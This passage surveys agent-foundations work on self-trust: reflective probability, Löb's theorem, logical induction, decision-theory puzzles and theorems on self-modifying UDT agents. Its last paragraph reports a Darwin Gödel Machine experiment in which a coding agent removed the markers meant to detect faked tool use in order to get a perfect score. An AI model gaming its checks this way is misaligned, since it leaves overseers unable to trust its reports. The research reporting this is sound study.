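The gap matters for a sentence such as "you give this sentence a probability below 30 per cent". If the reasoner gave it 20 per cent, it would be certain that this figure was below 30, and so certain of the sentence. If it gave it 40 per cent, it would be certain that the sentence was false. The only stable value is exactly 30 per cent. The reasoner is then certain that its probability lies between 29.99 and 30.01 per cent, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it lies just below 30. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that one can assign probabilities to all sentences in this way,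 but gives no method for computing them.

Stuart Armstrong showed in the same year that Löb's theorem has no counterpart here. The reasoner gives "0 = 1" probability 0, so by the reflection principle it is certain that its probability for "0 = 1" is below 10 per cent. It is therefore certain of "if I give '0 = 1' a probability of at least 50 per cent, then 0 = 1", because the premise is false. If Löb's theorem carried over, the reasoner would have to accept that 0 = 1. The same argument doesn't work in PA, because PA can't prove that "0 = 1" is unprovable.

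The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails at the third rule for boxes, □X → □□X, when □X means that a reasoner gives X a probability above some threshold. If it gives X a probability of 90 per cent, it can be certain only that this probability is above some figure short of 90 per cent, such as 89.99. As a result, the proof reaches its conclusion only for a slightly stricter threshold than the one in its self-referential sentence, so it can't go on to prove that sentence.

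This self-trust is limited. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) suggests that a reasonable system should be able to adopt the principle that whatever it proves has probability 1, since probability 1 doesn't entail truth. But the forum post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that a limit like Gödel's remains. A reasoner whose probabilities are coherent and obey the reflection principle must give probability 0 to the general claim that they have both properties.

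The procrastination paradox also affects Christiano's logic, which, according to *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, fails in much the same way as the agents that consult an oracle. Coherence doesn't prevent this, because a coherent reasoner can be certain that someone presses the button at some time and also certain, for each particular time, that nobody presses it then.

Gaifman's condition would exclude such beliefs. It requires the probability that someone ever presses the button to equal the limit, as t grows, of the probability that someone presses it by time t. But a reasoner that accepts PA and follows this condition for every arithmetical sentence must give every truth of arithmetic probability 1. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that arithmetic can't define such probabilities, because "has probability 1" would then define truth, contrary to Tarski's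 theorem. A less ambitious proposal gives each successor some chance of acting badly at random. Waiting then always carries a risk that the next agent won't press, so an agent that cares enough about the button eventually presses it.

### Beliefs that improve with computing time

The probabilities of 2013 suit a reasoner that in effect foresees the result of every computation, including its own. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and four colleagues (2016), describes a reasoner that a computer can run. It works like a market in which a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence turns out to be true, and the price of the share is the reasoner's probability. Traders are efficient programs that look for patterns in the prices and in the theorems proved so far. Each day the reasoner sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This is a weaker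 requirement than the classical one, that nobody can offer the reasoner bets on which it is certain to lose. Logical induction also combines two properties that MIRI had previously been able to get only separately, as it reported in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*. It gives about 10 per cent to the claim that a remote digit of pi is a 7, after noticing that the digits are evenly spread, and it respects logical relations between sentences before proving or refuting them.

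### Bets that never settle

The obvious way to use such a reasoner is to ask it for the expected utility of each action, on the condition that the agent takes it. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that an agent of this kind can still take the five-dollar bill. It faces the same choice every day, and each day it runs:

```
def A():
    if E(U, given A() = 10) > E(U, given A() = 5): return 10
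    return 5
```

Suppose one trader holds nearly all the money in the market. It bets that the utility will be 5 if the agent takes the five, and 0 if the agent takes the ten. No other trader has enough money to move the prices back, so the agent expects 5 from the five and 0 from the ten, and it takes the five. The first bet is correct, and the market cancels the second because the agent didn't take the ten. The trader loses nothing and can repeat both bets the next day.

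This is the same problem of spurious counterfactuals, but here the absurd claim about taking the ten persists because bets on it are settled only if the agent takes the ten. More data don't help while the agent keeps taking the five.

A reader suggested giving money to traders who bet that each action has at least a small chance of happening. The reply was that the trader can lose its second bet only if the agent actually takes the ten, and a belief that it might is not enough. Another commenter pointed out that ordered search with an oracle doesn't have this problem, so the fault might lie in the approximation. Someone agreed in reply that this example could be fixed by making the market accept everything already proved and follow the rules of propositional logic. But logical induction is meant for worlds in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to, and there the market would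 have no such proofs to accept.

The example is a worst case because it assumes that the misleading trader starts out rich. Commenters defended this assumption, arguing that a logical inductor's behaviour is hard to analyse in detail and that problems found this way probably correspond to real ones in very capable agents.

### Exploring at random

Garrabrant considers a repair in which the agent occasionally takes each action at random. The misleading trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the ten, and the agent learns what the ten is worth. It ends up taking the ten except when it acts at random.

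An agent that explores will eventually try disastrous actions if it makes enough decisions. Garrabrant thinks a more serious problem is that the agent can take the ten either because it expects more from it or because its exploration rule required it, and the two cases can have different consequences. For example, the troll under the bridge attacked agents when they crossed at random.

Newcomb's problem shows the damage without a troll. Suppose the agent gets the value of the bill plus 100 times the probability that a predictor gives to its taking the five. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent and can't foresee when it will explore. If the agent explores each action in 1 per cent of its decisions, the approximate payoffs are:

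| What the agent usually takes | Payoff for the five | Payoff for the ten |
|---|---|---|
| The five | 104 | 109 |
| The ten | 6 | 11 |

The agent finds by exploring that taking the ten yields 5 more than taking the five, whatever its habit. It therefore learns to take the ten and usually gets 11, although a habit of taking the five would have earned it 104. The agent can learn from its random choices what the ten yields under the current prediction, but not that a different habit would change the prediction. For the same reason, it learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it.

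### Deciding as if one did not know

Garrabrant's second obstacle arises when the agent knows too much. The agent sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and then takes a bill. A predictor that doesn't know the bit, but can foresee everything else about the agent, predicts which bill the agent would take on seeing a 0. If the prediction is the five and the bit is actually 1, the agent gets a large bonus.

With a bonus of 100, the best policy is to take the five on a 0 and the ten on a 1, which yields 5 or 110 and averages 57.5. An agent that learns from its payoffs takes the ten every time and gets 10. When it sees a 0, no bonus is available, so the ten looks better. When it sees a 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0. Before seeing the bit, the agent would prefer to bind itself to the better policy rather than rely on its own way of choosing. Garrabrant compares the better policy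 to refusing to say whether one knows a secret, even when one doesn't, so that the refusal reveals nothing when one does.

UDT normally solves such problems by choosing the policy that looks best from its prior, its beliefs before observing anything. This is harder when the agent learns by calculating. In an example from *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, a trustworthy predictor called Omega decides, before computing the millionth binary digit of pi, that if the digit is 1 it will pay $10,000 to an agent that would have handed over $100 had it been 0. The digit turns out to be 0, and Omega asks for the $100. To an agent that thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely, agreeing is worth $4,950 on average. An agent that has already calculated the digit refuses because it expects only to lose $100. The less informed agent therefore has a reason not to learn more, and an agent that keeps proving theorems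 will abandon policies it used to endorse.

One response is to judge policies from a prior that is deliberately ignorant of mathematics. The post constructs one by drawing sentences at random and keeping each that is consistent with those already kept, according to a decidable extension of the provability logic GL. A sentence's probability is its chance of ending up in the collection. If the agent learns that PA has proved that exactly one of several sentences is true, its probabilities for those sentences add up to 1, whether its own theorem prover or someone else's found the proof. This gives the agent a reason to approve of its own later discoveries. But the post doesn't show that the agent's beliefs become coherent as it proves more, and a long, failed search for a proof of a sentence doesn't lower that sentence's probability.

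### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, revisit the question of successors using expected utility instead of proof. They say that a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties isn't motivated to change them over time. They describe this as trust between an agent at one moment, the trustor, and an agent at another, the trustee. The trustor trusts the trustee if it doesn't prefer to modify the trustee when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times or different agents, such as a person and an AI system.

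Some of the agent's actions modify what it will do in other situations. In the paper, every such action has a harmless look-alike. If a robot can rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron, the look-alike is pretending to solder in a way that no observer could distinguish from the real thing. Every policy that includes self-modification therefore has an ordinary counterpart with the same outward behaviour, in which the agent pretends to modify itself and later chooses to do what the modification would have forced.

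The results cover two versions of UDT. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, while UDT 1.0 chooses only its response to the current observation and treats its other choices as uncertain. As a result, UDT 1.0 can settle on a worse policy. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If UDT 1.0 assigns a probability of more than two thirds to its other press being red, it presses red too.

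| Version | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.1 | Policy fairness | It never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy |
| UDT 1.0 | Policy fairness and policy coordination | It never strictly prefers a self-modifying action |
| UDT 1.0 | Faith in joint argmax, knowledge of its own decision procedure, and limits on self-modification, among others | It never strictly prefers a self-modifying action |

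Policy fairness is the assumption that utility depends only on outward behaviour. Without some such condition, an agent could get less utility just for keeping its design. The theorem for UDT 1.1 follows because every self-modifying policy has an equivalent without self-modification that yields the same utility. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every choice in advance, so no part of the agent has to trust another, and because no powerful agent could plan that way.

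For UDT 1.0, policy coordination rules out traps like the one with the buttons. This is the assumption that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as its own action in the same situation. Suppose the agent strictly preferred to modify itself. The ordinary equivalent of its policy is just as good overall, so the agent must rate the ordinary action at least as highly as the modification, which contradicts the strict preference. The proof works, but the trust comes directly from the premise. The agent trusts itself because of what the paper calls a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

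The third theorem makes the agent reason about how it chooses. Each modification may now force only one later action, and that action may not itself be a modification. The argument runs as follows:

1. Modifying itself is worth the same as performing the look-alike and then taking the forced action voluntarily. This is a finer version of the fairness assumption.
2. That is worth at most as much as the best combination of an ordinary action now and any action later.
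3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least this much if it takes the best ordinary action now and, later, whatever action a search for the best combination would select.
4. By a further assumption about coordination, the agent is certain that its own later choice, made separately, will be that same action.
5. The agent knows that it follows this procedure, so the best ordinary action already has this value, and modifying itself gains nothing.

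The theorem appears to satisfy the Vingean principle, because the agent doesn't have to know which action it will take later. The argument depends mostly on step 3. Suppose the agent thinks a certain later action is worth 8 but expects only 7 from whatever its later search selects. It would then prefer to force that action now. Faith in joint argmax rules out this doubt. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

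The proof also needs expectations about the agent's own expectations. Christiano's construction could supply them consistently, but no computer can carry it out. Logical induction runs on a computer, but its early beliefs can be almost anything, and UDT would judge every policy by them. The paper's goal is for UDT to act on later information whenever doing so loses nothing. Its example is a variant of the bet with Omega. Omega tosses a coin of unknown bias, asks for $10 on heads, and pays $100 on tails if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it saw, UDT uses them as evidence and pays only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, UDT ignores the ones it saw and always pays.

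Nobody has yet made a logical inductor reason this way. One difficulty is that its "observations" are changes in its whole list of beliefs, and a sentence that describes the list is longer than any sentence on it. Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for such long sentences, under which each change counts as ordinary learning from evidence. However, an agent can satisfy these rules by being certain that its beliefs will never change.

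### Weaker assumptions

A later paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent some doubt about its later choices. If its expectation in step 3 falls short by at most ε, a self-modification can look at most ε better than the best ordinary action. In the example above, the shortfall is 1. The paper then shows that the average shortfall tends to zero for an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the results. The agent may still see an advantage in modifying itself on particular occasions.

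The other steps need further conditions. One option is to assume that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. A weaker condition is that the action the agent actually takes in the first situation is the best response to anything it might do in the second, but the agent may then fall short of the best overall result. The third option is exploration, in which the agent tries every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It never has to try a real self-modification, because the look-alike and the forced action together are worth the same as the real one.

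Exploration has the same drawbacks here as before. An agent that makes the decision only once can't explore, and the theorem assumes that each combination of actions has a fixed average reward. That assumption fails in Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, where the payoff for taking the ten depends on which bill the agent usually takes. The paper also keeps the rule that a modification may change only one choice, which Demski and colleagues call severe. They expect some limit of this kind to remain, because an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good until it has seen all the consequences.

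Demski has continued in a different direction. Notes he posted as abramdemski (2025) describe an attempt to improve the theorems by letting instances of UDT communicate, an idea from Garrabrant. His later essay *coherent care* defends UDT but concedes that its need for a prior is "a real cost". A decision problem doesn't come with a prior, so the designer has to supply one and decide, among other things, which mathematical truths it should already contain. Demski thinks this drawback is especially serious when a person and an AI system describe the world in different terms, because they may not share a prior from which to judge each other's policies.

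### Testing each new version

Engineers who build self-modifying programs have mostly replaced proof with testing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named their *Darwin Gödel Machine* after Schmidhuber's design but dropped the proof searcher, because in practice nobody can prove that most changes to a complex program are improvements. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, has one of them rewrite its own code, and tests the new version on a benchmark. Its score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repair tasks, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the method by letting the system also rewrite the procedure that produces the rewrites, and reports gains outside coding too, such as in reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. These results show that a program can improve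 itself without first proving that each change is an improvement, but a benchmark measures only how a version did on the tasks in it. In one experiment with the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the researchers rewarded agents for no longer pretending to have used their tools, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the pretence. A version that passes a test may still behave differently on other tasks or approve a bad successor, and Schmidhuber's target theorem was meant to guard against these risks.
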